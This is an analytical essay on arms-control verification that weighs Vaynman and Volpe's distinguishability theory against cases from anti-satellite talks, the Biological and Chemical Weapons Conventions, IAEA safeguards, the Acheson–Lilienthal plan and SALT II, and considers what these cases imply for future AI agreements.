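The treaty also did not restrict most anti-satellite weapons. According to *ASAT Arms Control*, a 1985 history by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, it does not cover interceptors based on the ground or armed with conventional explosives. It does not even cover nuclear-armed interceptors that fly straight up to their targets without entering orbit. The United States had operated such interceptors on Pacific islands since 1963, and the Soviet Union began testing an anti-satellite system in 1968.

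Over the following decade, satellites became more widely used, and their permitted and prohibited uses became harder to tell apart. A craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The superpowers began to use satellites to support their conventional forces, with tasks such as navigation and targeting, and companies used them for shipping and surveying. Satellites remained expensive to build, but commercial services made access cheaper. An inspector who examined a satellite might now learn about much more than the nuclear forces.

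### The talks and the Space Shuttle

New Soviet anti-satellite tests between 1976 and 1978 worried American officials. In March 1977 President Carter announced that he had proposed mutual restraint on anti-satellite weapons. That same month, the Defense Department said it was accelerating its military space programmes. American and Soviet delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern in early 1979, and in Vienna from April to June 1979.

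In August 1977, senior American officials agreed that verification "would be extremely difficult" because so many spacecraft with other purposes could also serve as weapons. Vaynman and Volpe report that the Soviets repeatedly asked at the talks to include the coming American Space Shuttle among the banned systems. The Americans considered the Shuttle civilian and refused, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check that it would never attack a satellite. The Americans also suspected that Soviet satellites might conceal weapons.

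Vaynman and Volpe also list failed negotiations in 1981–82, but the two sides hardly negotiated. The Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty to the United Nations in August 1981 and another in 1983, and *ASAT Arms Control* records that the United States refused to negotiate on either. The first draft prohibited weapons in orbit, including on "piloted space vessels of multiple use", a description that fits the Shuttle. In the memo *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, Stearman (1981), a member of the National Security Council staff, agreed with State Department analysts that the shuttle Columbia's performance might have prompted the proposal.

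The 1983 draft would have gone further, eliminating existing anti-satellite systems and forbidding any military use of manned spacecraft. The United States was unlikely to accept this because it used the Shuttle to launch government satellites, including some that monitored Soviet compliance with arms control agreements.

In a March 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration said that verifying compliance with a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons was impossible because some systems built for other missions had inherent anti-satellite capabilities. It said more cooperative monitoring might help, but giving the Soviets access to American space systems could create "an unacceptable risk" of exposing protected information and could also harm civilian uses of space. The administration described both the detection problem and the disclosure problem almost forty years before Vaynman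 and Volpe did.

Negotiations on space weapons resumed in Geneva in 1985 as part of wider arms talks. Vaynman and Volpe date the last failed round on anti-satellite weapons to 1987–89. American officials insisted that a ban would need on-site inspections but would not accept the security risks of being inspected. But in the same period the superpowers agreed to elaborate missile inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991.

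### Was it verification or politics?

The main rival explanation for the failure is that détente, the easing of superpower tension in the 1970s, had ended. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the Carter-era talks never resumed. Vaynman and Volpe reply that disagreements over distinguishing weapons from peaceful spacecraft had stalled the talks well before the invasion. They add that the two governments signed the SALT II missile treaty in June 1979, so relations were still good enough for an agreement on a more distinguishable technology.

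The comparison with SALT II is useful because the politics were roughly the same. But SALT II had been negotiated for years, and the anti-satellite talks for only one. It is also doubtful that the anti-satellite talks had stalled. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, Secretary of State Vance told the Soviet ambassador in May 1979 that the Vienna round was "making progress", and welcomed the start of work on a joint draft text. Vance had reason to sound hopeful to the ambassador, but starting a joint draft is still some evidence of progress. The round ended in June because both sides felt they needed further study at home. The invasion may well have ended talks that could still have succeeded.

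Détente is a much weaker explanation for the failure of 1987–89, when the superpowers were willing to accept missile inspections. That failure is therefore the better evidence for Vaynman and Volpe's view.

A third explanation is that the United States wanted anti-satellite weapons of its own. In the late 1970s, Washington considered the Soviet system operational, while the American one was untested. *ASAT Arms Control* notes that an indefinite ban on testing might have locked the United States into an inferior position. In *U.S. Position Regarding Anti-Satellites (ASAT)*, a memo to President Carter, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski quotes Defense Secretary Harold Brown as saying that "we must test against targets in space" to have confidence in an American interceptor.

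The Reagan administration had similar motives. In the letter that accompanied the 1984 report (Reagan Library, 1984), Reagan listed verification as one of several obstacles to a ban. Another was the threat from Soviet satellites that could find and target American forces. Perfect verification would not have removed this objection, because a ban would have protected those satellites. The 1981 Soviet draft would also have prohibited space-based missile defences, which Reagan later planned to develop.

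Considering a narrower agreement helps separate these motives. The administration's argument about verification concerned a comprehensive ban, which would have had to cover every spacecraft that might serve as a weapon. A ban on testing dedicated weapons against targets in space should have been easier to monitor, since the Americans had been following Soviet tests for years. In June 1984 the Soviets offered a mutual moratorium on tests and deployment, to begin when talks opened. The United States was willing to discuss space weapons but would not agree to the moratorium.

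Distinguishability therefore probably explains why the parties could not agree on a comprehensive ban, but it does not fully explain why they reached no agreement at all. In the illustration's terms, Washington may have thought a ban was worth much less than 10, in which case even modest harm from exposed secrets would have been enough to prevent one.

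## What the record of agreements shows

The histories of rockets and satellites fit the theory fairly well, but two cases could fit by chance. Vaynman and Volpe therefore also apply the theory to every weapon technology they could identify, 24 in all.

### How the data set works

Vaynman and Volpe include any technology that states have used in the modern era as a weapon or a weapon platform, meaning a vehicle or delivery system that carries weapons to a target. According to their online appendix, they started from the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich's list of military revolutions and compared it with economists' data on the spread of technologies and US government lists of critical technologies. They then used the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 to check that they had not missed any technology that states had limited. The final list ranges from airships and torpedoes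 to lasers and cyber weapons.

Five of the technologies (biotechnology, drones, firearms, rockets and space) changed so much that each counts as two episodes, one for each period, which brings the total to 29. Military rifles, for example, count as hard to distinguish from civilian ones until 1840, because hunters and a few specialist soldiers used much the same gun. They count as easy to distinguish after that, because armies adopted mass-produced rifles that fired much faster than a hunter needed.

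For each episode, a researcher defines the technology, traces its development, scores its distinguishability and integration as high or low, and records any attempt to limit it. Vaynman and Volpe judge the outcome by whether states signed an agreement, how it provides for monitoring, how much it covers, and whether negotiators complained about detection or disclosure. They then grade how well the episode supports their theory.

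| Zone | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Strong support | Moderate | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive zone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dead zone | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Detection constraint | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Disclosure constraint | 16 | 16 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 29 | 22 | 23 | 1 | 5 |

The third column includes any agreement, however narrow, even those that victors imposed on defeated countries. In the last three columns, no episode counts against the theory.

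Most conventional weapons fall under the disclosure constraint, so states limited them but were careful about what inspectors could see. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections, since intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction. Under the Korean Armistice Agreement, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry. Where the problem was detection, states either accepted inspectors in nuclear and chemical plants or limited only what was easy to see. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their production. In the dead zone, states considered limits on cyber weapons, drones and space weapons but agreed on none. The only treaty there is the Biological Weapons Convention.

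### How much the counts can support

The clearest pattern is that states reached at least one agreement in all 18 episodes where the technology was easy to distinguish, but in only 4 of the 11 where it was hard. If the seven episodes without an agreement had been distributed at random among the 29, the chance that all seven would involve hard-to-distinguish technologies would be about 1 in 4,700.

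The evidence that the dead zone is a separate region is much weaker. Among the hard-to-distinguish technologies, states reached agreements in 3 of the 6 episodes under the detection constraint and 1 of the 5 in the dead zone. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in three. Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism about AI depends on the dead zone, but these data provide little evidence of how much wide use adds to the difficulty of reaching agreement.

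Five of the episodes are also weak tests, and Vaynman and Volpe reasonably grade them as neutral. Victors imposed the limits on airships, railcars and torpedoes after a war, and a defeated country has to accept inspection whatever the technology. Early rifles took so long to reload that most infantry did not want them, so governments had little reason to negotiate about them. As of 2021, hypersonic vehicles were still mostly in testing, and no governments had tried to negotiate limits on them.

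But Vaynman and Volpe grade motor vehicles as strong support. The weapon is the "technical", a pickup truck with a heavy gun mounted in the back, and they record no attempt to limit it. There is probably no treaty on armed pickup trucks because hardly anyone wanted one, as with early rifles. A consistent grade would be neutral, which would make the totals 22 strong, 1 moderate and 6 neutral.

Without those six episodes, the count is 15 agreements in 15 episodes for easily distinguished technologies and 4 in 8 for the others. The probability of a gap this large arising by chance rises to about 1 in 126, which is still low. Within the hard-to-distinguish group, the comparison becomes 3 of 4 against 1 of 4, a gap that chance would produce about a quarter of the time.

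These calculations treat the episodes as independent, which they are not. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe covered aircraft, armoured vehicles and artillery, so a single negotiation helped produce several successes. The episodes also differ in length, and a longer one gives states more chances to agree. The median episode under the disclosure constraint lasts nearly 120 years, compared with 51 in the dead zone. Armoured vehicles count as a success for the whole period from 1914 to 2020, even though the delegates at Geneva in 1932 could not agree on tanks.

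How to classify the drone case can depend heavily on what counts as an outcome. Vaynman and Volpe record no new agreement between states for the years after 2006. But the Missile Technology Control Regime, an older arrangement among exporting countries, was still in force and covered about 7% of drone systems in 2012. Vaynman and Volpe reasonably call this erosion, but it is not quite the absence of any agreement.

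### The same researchers coded causes and outcomes

A more basic problem is that Vaynman and Volpe scored both the technologies and the results. Their codebook doesn't prevent the person scoring a technology from knowing how the talks about it ended. One of its questions is whether people at the time worried about telling military from civilian uses. Negotiators are among the people most likely to have voiced that worry, so a difficult negotiation can lower the distinguishability score that is supposed to explain it.

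The zones depend on judgement too. Vaynman and Volpe put chemical technology and modern biotechnology in different zones, although their scores were identical. To decide whether low military or high civilian integration mattered more, they examined how military and commercial interests argued over possible treaties. They found that chemical companies were used to government inspection and had few valuable secrets left by the 1990s, so governments could persuade them to accept inspectors. Biotechnology companies had more to protect and resisted inspection more strongly.

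That account of why the two treaties differ is plausible, but it draws on the same negotiations whose results the zones are meant to predict. If both technologies had been placed in the dead zone based on their scores alone, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has intrusive inspections, would have been a clear counterexample.

Vaynman and Volpe also grade their cases generously. Under the detection constraint, they count three outcomes as strong support: a nuclear treaty with intrusive inspections, a protocol with no inspections, and a missile freeze that the superpowers never agreed to. Each reading is defensible, because the protocol was narrow and the freeze failed over inspections. But a theory that fits such different outcomes is hard to disprove, so their best evidence is what officials wrote at the time, more than the total of 23. Rockets and satellites are the two cases they document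 most fully, but changes in surveillance and in what the superpowers wanted also explain part of the result there.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons. Few technologies have peaceful and military uses that are harder to tell apart. A laboratory that grows a dangerous germ to study a disease needs much the same equipment as one that grows it for a weapon, and a state can hide a small weapons programme inside a medical institute. States still agreed to a complete ban, even though the treaty had no system for verifying it.

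The negotiators deliberately left out verification. According to the studies Vaynman and Volpe cite, it would have required inspections the Soviet Union would not accept. The United States went ahead anyway because it saw little military value in biological weapons and had already decided to end its own programme. American officials assumed that the Soviets would also see little value in the weapons and so have little reason to cheat.

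The Soviet government instead expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts disagreed for years about whether to believe them. A senior scientist from the programme defected to Britain in 1989 and described it, and in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that it had existed. The theory predicts this kind of cheating, in which a civilian organisation provides cover for weapons work. Other governments learned about the programme mainly through an accident and from people who had worked in it. Satellite photographs of the buildings could not have shown whether the work inside was for weapons.

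From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have introduced declarations and visits to relevant sites. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and Vaynman and Volpe date the effort's failure to 2002. By then, equipment that could be used for either peaceful or weapons work had spread to "almost every corner of the world", so effective verification would have been very intrusive. The biotechnology industry strongly opposed inspections.

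The Biological Weapons Convention still has no verification system, more than fifty years after it opened for signature. A working group set up in 2022 has to recommend ways to strengthen the convention in seven areas, one of which is compliance and verification. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), delegates who met in August 2026 made progress on a body to review new science but remained deeply divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and equipment. They had five negotiating days left before the group reports to a review conference in 2027. CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives December as the deadline and describes much unfinished work.

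The convention refutes one version of the precondition, that states will not sign an agreement unless they can tell permitted from prohibited activity. It is a very good illustration of a different version, that when states cannot tell the two apart, they need a great deal of access to verify the agreement.

The version of the claim in which states "make no agreements, or make agreements that fail" is harder to test, because almost any treaty on such a technology will look like a failure to somebody. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that no treaty might have been better than one with such compliance problems. Whether that is right depends on what governments would have done without the treaty. The Soviet Union would probably have had a programme anyway, and the United States was giving up its own regardless, so the main harm to the United States may have been false confidence. The main benefit would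 be that the ban kept other countries from starting programmes. That benefit may be large, but it is very hard to measure, for the same reason that the violations were.

The convention also helps show when the precondition applies. As with nuclear weapons in orbit, American officials thought they could sign without much monitoring because the other side would gain little by cheating. This time they were guessing how much the weapons were worth to Moscow, and they guessed wrong. The same reasoning would be hard to apply to a technology that both rivals openly consider decisive.

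The convention falls in the dead zone partly because Vaynman and Volpe begin the modern period of biotechnology in 1953, when the structure of DNA was discovered. By their own account, though, the technology's range of uses "exploded" only in 1973, when scientists learned to modify living organisms genetically, and regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982. If the period began in 1973, the dead zone would contain no new treaties limiting weapons. But the convention would then fall under the detection constraint, where the theory predicts intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities. The convention is a broad ban with no inspections, so it would fit the theory poorly there too.

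### Scoring verification

Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, approach the record differently. They ask whether states build stronger verification systems for more dangerous weapons. During a two-day research event at Uppsala University, they gave 31 agreements a score from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. The score combines six features:

- the number of verification mechanisms;
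- how deep inspectors' access goes;
- whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them;
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover;
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties;
- provisions for national technical means.

They chose the weights themselves, giving the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. On average, agreements on high-risk weapons score about 14 points higher than agreements on low-risk ones, but there are many exceptions. The table shows some of the scores beside Vaynman and Volpe's coding of the main technology involved.

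| Agreement | Score | Technology | Distinguishability | Military integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | Long-range missiles | High | Low |
| New START | 56.84 | Long-range missiles | High | Low |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 53.74 | Shorter-range missiles | High | High |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 | Nuclear plants | Low | Low |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | Biotechnology | Low | Low (but high civilian) |

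The missile treaties score highest, although long-range missiles would need less inspection than nuclear plants if states inspected mainly to tell military from civilian uses. States also inspect for other reasons, such as counting warheads or finding mobile launchers. The scores fit the disclosure constraint somewhat better, since three of the top four agreements cover technologies with few uses, where a visit reveals little else. The exception is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that its inspections were due to end after a set period, which limited what each side could learn.

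Wan and colleagues think politics explains the outliers better than the danger of the weapons does. In their view, the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on thorough verification because each had the same incentive and ability to demand it, while agreements among many states tend to have weaker checks. This explanation fits the two START treaties well but fits the Iran deal badly, because several powers negotiated that deal and inspectors examined only one country's nuclear programme.

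The scores don't show how much politics mattered and how much technology did. Wan and colleagues do not measure political conditions or distinguishability, so their explanation rests on their interpretation of the cases. The scores also measure what a treaty provides for, which may differ from what it needs. The Antarctic Treaty scores 17.35, slightly less than the Biological Weapons Convention, but it is much easier to notice a military base in Antarctica than a weapons programme in a vaccine laboratory. Vaynman and Volpe concede that states may have failed to insist on monitoring in the convention because they needed an agreement politically or misjudged Soviet intentions.

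### The technologies missing from the data set

The most important limitation for AI is that Vaynman and Volpe exclude any technology that cannot be a weapon or weapon platform by itself. This rules out components, technologies that improve other weapons, support and logistics, and the means of production. Their appendix gives 12 examples of excluded technologies, including electricity, railways, semiconductors and high-performance computers. They would code 10 of the 12, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, as hard to distinguish and highly integrated.

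Vaynman and Volpe exclude these technologies because "the baseline benefits from mutual restraint are low". Rivals never had much to gain from jointly limiting electricity, for example, so the lack of a treaty on it doesn't show whether they could have verified one. Including these technologies would have filled the dead zone with apparent confirmations, since by Vaynman and Volpe's account states have made no agreements to limit them.

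In the conclusion of their article, Vaynman and Volpe forecast that efforts to control AI will fail, describing it as "an enabling technology for numerous other capabilities." By their own rules, AI in this broad sense would not have qualified for the data set, so the 29 outcomes cannot directly confirm the forecast. Their reasoning about detection and disclosure may still apply to AI, because that reasoning does not depend on whether a technology is a weapon.

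They can reply that some uses of AI fall within their cases. They exclude information technology in general but include cyber weapons, which they define as applications designed to break into computer systems or disrupt them. Cyber weapons are in the dead zone, and no agreement limits them. An AI system built to attack networks would probably belong with cyber weapons, and an armed drone that chooses its own targets would belong with drones. The general-purpose model behind such systems is the difficult case, because the same model may also write software for a bank.

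The boundary is not entirely firm either. Vaynman and Volpe exclude means of production as a category, but their nuclear case is largely about plants that produce enriched uranium and plutonium. A researcher who defined AI weapons to include the data centres that train the models could cite that case as precedent.

States have also agreed to limits on some of the excluded technologies. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which a group of countries coordinates its export controls, covers advanced computers and electronics as well as arms. Vaynman and Volpe discuss it among the agreements on naval vessels, and they generally accept export controls as a form of arms control. By that standard, an international agreement has limited high-performance computers, although it restricts sales to others and lets members build as many as they like.

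Neither the 29 episodes nor the excluded examples include an enabling technology that rivals badly wanted to restrain in each other and were also willing to restrain in themselves. Such a case would be the most directly relevant to AI.

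## How treaties create a difference that can be checked

Vaynman and Volpe's data set treats distinguishability as a property of the technology itself. But negotiators also choose what to limit, and a good choice can give inspectors a difference to look for that isn't inherent in the technology. Vaynman and Volpe allow for this when they predict that states facing a severe detection problem will narrow their agreements to activities they can monitor.

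Such a rule usually limits a proxy, something easy to observe that stands in for what the parties worry about. For example, governments fear gas attacks, so a treaty can require chemical companies to report how many tonnes of certain ingredients they handle. Every proxy burdens some harmless activity and misses some dangerous activity. The agreements below differ a good deal in which of these errors they lead to.

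### Banning a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, as the League of Nations committee had done in 1932. Any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for something the convention allows, such as industry, medicine or research into protective equipment. This rule, which diplomats call the general purpose criterion, covers even chemicals that nobody has invented yet, but inspectors cannot observe what an owner intends.

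The definition therefore adds that the types and quantities of a chemical must be consistent with the permitted purpose. A laboratory with a few grams of nerve agent may well be testing antidotes, but that would not explain ten tonnes. This lets inspectors partly check a stated purpose by identifying the chemical and measuring how much of it there is.

Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, make the checking manageable. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a student simulation of the treaty's governing body, Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose. Schedule 2 chemicals have larger civilian markets and Schedule 3 chemicals larger still, and the reporting thresholds rise with them.

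| Category | Example | Yearly amount that usually triggers a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 grams, for research or medicine |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | 1 tonne for most chemicals |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | 30 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Much of the chemical industry | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for those containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

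A country must submit its first declarations within 30 days of the convention taking effect for it, according to *Information About the Convention*, from India's national authority for the treaty. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then visit some of the declared plants, where they compare the equipment and records with the declaration and can take samples. The OPCW also has a network of outside laboratories that must pass regular proficiency tests. An inspector at a pesticide factory therefore only has to check whether the site contains listed chemicals, or amounts of them, that the declaration doesn't explain, and doesn't have to work out what the managers want.

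This works less well for chemicals that are not on the lists. Chlorine is not listed because cities worldwide use it to treat water, but using it as a weapon still violates the convention. In 2023, OPCW investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Reporting rules for chemical plants could hardly have revealed that plan before the attack.

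The Novichok nerve agents show a different gap. Soviet chemists developed them decades ago, and the general purpose criterion always prohibited them as weapons, but they were not on any schedule until members added them to Schedule 1 in 2019. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. The following March, attackers used a Novichok agent against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blames Russian military intelligence, and Russia denies involvement.

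Under the convention, any member that suspects cheating outside the declared plants can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, so verification relied mostly on routine inspections, which depend on the lists.

### Counting what is allowed

In the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. They kept the right to make nuclear fuel if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check what they did with it. An American official explained in a 1967 memo, which Vaynman and Volpe quote, that outsiders could often find a nuclear plant but usually could not tell what went on inside without inspection.

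Because the parties permitted the dangerous material, inspectors have to measure it. A plant's operator reports how much uranium and plutonium enters, leaves and stays on the site. Inspectors count items, weigh containers, take samples, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. If the books show 500 kilograms and the store holds 480, the operator has to explain the missing 20.

The level of enrichment matters as well as the weight. Only about 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that easily sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share by removing the other atoms. If a plant started with 1,000 atoms and lost none of the seven, about 156 atoms would remain at 4.5% enrichment, which is suitable for a power station. About 35 would remain at 20%, 12 at 60%, and 8 at 90%, which is weapons grade. By the time uranium reaches 60%, the plant has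 removed nearly all the other atoms.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary classifies uranium enriched to 20% or more as "high enriched" and counts it as material for direct use in a weapon. The glossary also defines a "significant quantity", the approximate amount with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in high-enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, which at 4.5% enrichment would take more than a tonne and a half of fuel.

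Iran's stockpile shows how these definitions work in practice. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA puts it at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If all of it is at 60%, the calculation is

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

This is close to the ten bombs that the agency's director general has mentioned as a possibility. How often inspectors should visit depends on how fast a state could make bomb parts from its material. The glossary's estimate is one to three weeks for pure compounds of high-enriched uranium and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should check material like Iran's every month.

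#### Where the accounting breaks down

Small measurement errors add up in a large plant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 0.5%. The uncertainty is 40 kilograms, or five significant quantities, and a thief who took a little at a time might hide the loss within it. The glossary lists other ways to hide missing material, such as using dummy fuel assemblies or borrowing material from another plant during an inspection.

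The thresholds also depend partly on money. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. Adopting the lower figure would require the agency to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes it as chronically underfunded. Moore also warns that the significant quantity is not the minimum needed for a bomb. A state could in principle divert less than the amount inspectors aim to detect and still have enough for a weapon.

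More fundamentally, a count covers only what a state has declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside the civilian work that inspectors were visiting. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

Accounting also needs an unbroken record. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, in a 12-day campaign that the United States later joined. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed facilities. In November 2026 the agency reported that it did not know the new plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.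 The agency has also been unable to verify the main stockpile since the bombing. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, noted in a statement to the agency's board that inspectors had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the declared material.

The parties to the Iran dispute agree on what 60% enrichment means, and an inspector with access could measure it. They disagree about access, partly because Iran is concerned about what inspections would disclose. According to the Associated Press, Iran has complained about American threats and about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. It has also insisted that nobody misuse what the International Atomic Energy Agency learns.

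#### Why states let the inspectors in

Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted such intrusive checks because nuclear technology was isolated. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but only about nuclear technology, and they mentioned no wider military secrets. They also thought that if Moscow could confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, it would have less reason to attack.

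Other scholars put more weight on pressure from the superpowers, or on the concessions that smaller states won in return for joining. These explanations are compatible with Vaynman and Volpe's, since a state is easier to persuade when inspection has few drawbacks for it.

But the main rivals did not accept full inspection. The treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep their nuclear weapons, and they open only the civilian facilities they choose. When the IAEA plans its checks in these countries, it even considers that they might withdraw material without notice. The nuclear regime is therefore better evidence that inspectors can monitor a dual-use industry than that two great powers would accept such monitoring.

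### Reserving the dangerous step

American planners had considered a much more radical solution in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. A committee led by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, how the world might control atomic energy. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously that a ban on bombs would fail if it relied mainly on inspection.

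They started from the overlap between civilian and military nuclear work. They cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant of the kind then in use would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. The inspectors would have to know where a country's scientists, and probably its students, were working. Good scientists would not want such a dreary job. An inspector unaware of a new production method would not know what to look for.

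So they proposed to change what counted as a violation. An international body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own and run everything they classed as dangerous:

- uranium mines, and to a lesser extent thorium mines;
- enrichment plants;
- reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it;
- research on atomic explosives.

Countries and companies could do the rest, including medical research with radioactive tracers and the operation of certain power reactors. If a government opened its own uranium mine, that would be a violation whatever it planned to do with the ore, so nobody would have to wait for evidence of misuse. Barnard and colleagues called such a mine a "red light".

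The plan needed a bottleneck, a step required to make any bomb. Obtaining uranium was such a step, because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that the problem would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

The list of safe activities also relied on "denaturing," which proved less reliable. Denaturing means mixing a bomb material with another isotope, a variety of the same element that chemical methods cannot separate from it. The mixture still works in a reactor but is much harder to use in a bomb. After some public confusion, twelve scientists connected with the Manhattan Project, including Oppenheimer, clarified through the State Department that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety (statement reposted as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). They wrote that a country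 could build the plants to reverse it and process enough material for a significant number of bombs in one to three years.

The idea still applies to uranium through the 20% enrichment line, since low-enriched uranium is uranium diluted with the less useful isotope. It mostly no longer applies to plutonium, because the IAEA treats almost any isotopic mixture of it as direct-use material and exempts it only if at least 80% is plutonium-238. Barnard and colleagues had warned that the boundary between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed", which was one reason they wanted the international authority to do its own research.

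The consultants were also right to be cautious about enrichment. The plants of 1946 were enormous and used a great deal of electricity, but the consultants pointed out that no law of nature required this. Engineers later developed gas centrifuges, which need far less space and power. A country can put them underground, which can make them hard to find, as the IAEA's difficulty in locating the Isfahan plant shows. Under the 1946 plan, finding such a plant would at least have been enough to establish a violation.

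Governments never tried the plan. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, added fixed penalties for violations and ruled out using the veto to escape them. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history by F. G. Gosling, the original report had deliberately avoided both subjects. The Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto. According to Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War*, it also rejected the plan because the plan would have stopped the Soviet programme while leaving the United States far ahead until the parties had settled the details. The Soviets abstained in the vote of 31 December 1946, and the Department of Energy's history calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

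The failure is weak evidence about whether the checking would have worked, and better evidence of how much governments would have had to give up. They would have lost national control of an industry they expected to be valuable, and the consultants estimated that about half of all atomic power would have come from the international monopoly. This approach makes violations unusually easy to recognise because it also bans a great deal of harmless activity.

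### Marks that a satellite can see

The SALT II treaty of 1979 capped each side's missile launchers and heavy bombers at a combined 2,400. Air forces use similar airframes for bombers, tankers and patrol aircraft, so a government might have been tempted to evade the cap by calling some of its bombers tankers. A ban on whole classes of aircraft would have solved this problem, but both sides would have had to give up a great deal.

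Under the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), an aircraft that would otherwise count as a heavy bomber did not count if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The other side had to be able to verify those features with its own satellites and other national technical means. A missing bomb bay might qualify, but a stripe on the tail would not, because a bomber with a stripe can still drop bombs.

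The treaty applied this rule to the Soviet Union's 31 Myasishchev tankers, a type it listed as a heavy bomber. The Soviet Union promised to give them the required differences within six months of the treaty taking effect. The negotiators thus agreed to create a physical distinction where none existed, and the party that wanted the exemption had to make the changes.

Sometimes a difference in appearance was enough. Existing heavy bombers without long-range cruise missiles had to look different from those that carried them, but the difference did not have to affect what the aircraft could do. The United States gave its missile-carrying B-52G bombers a rounded fairing where the wing met the fuselage, which a satellite could photograph. This lower standard made sense because every B-52 already counted towards the overall limit, so mistaking one kind for the other would have affected only a narrower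 limit within it.

Sometimes the parties simply agreed to treat similar systems differently. The Tupolev-142, a Soviet submarine hunter, was closely related to the Tupolev-95 bomber. Under the treaty, it counted as a different type as long as it kept its current configuration, and the parties agreed that this set no precedent.

The negotiators also wrote counting rules for differences that were not visible from outside. A missile with several independently aimed warheads may look the same as one with a single warhead. So if either side had ever flight-tested a type of missile with two or more such warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The rule overcounted, but it removed the benefit of hiding how many warheads a missile carried. For similar reasons, the treaty counted all the missile launchers in the Soviet areas of Derazhnya and Pervomaysk as launchers for multiple-warhead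 missiles.

Unarmed drones did not count as cruise missiles if they looked different from cruise missiles, and neither side was allowed to convert them into long-range cruise missiles.

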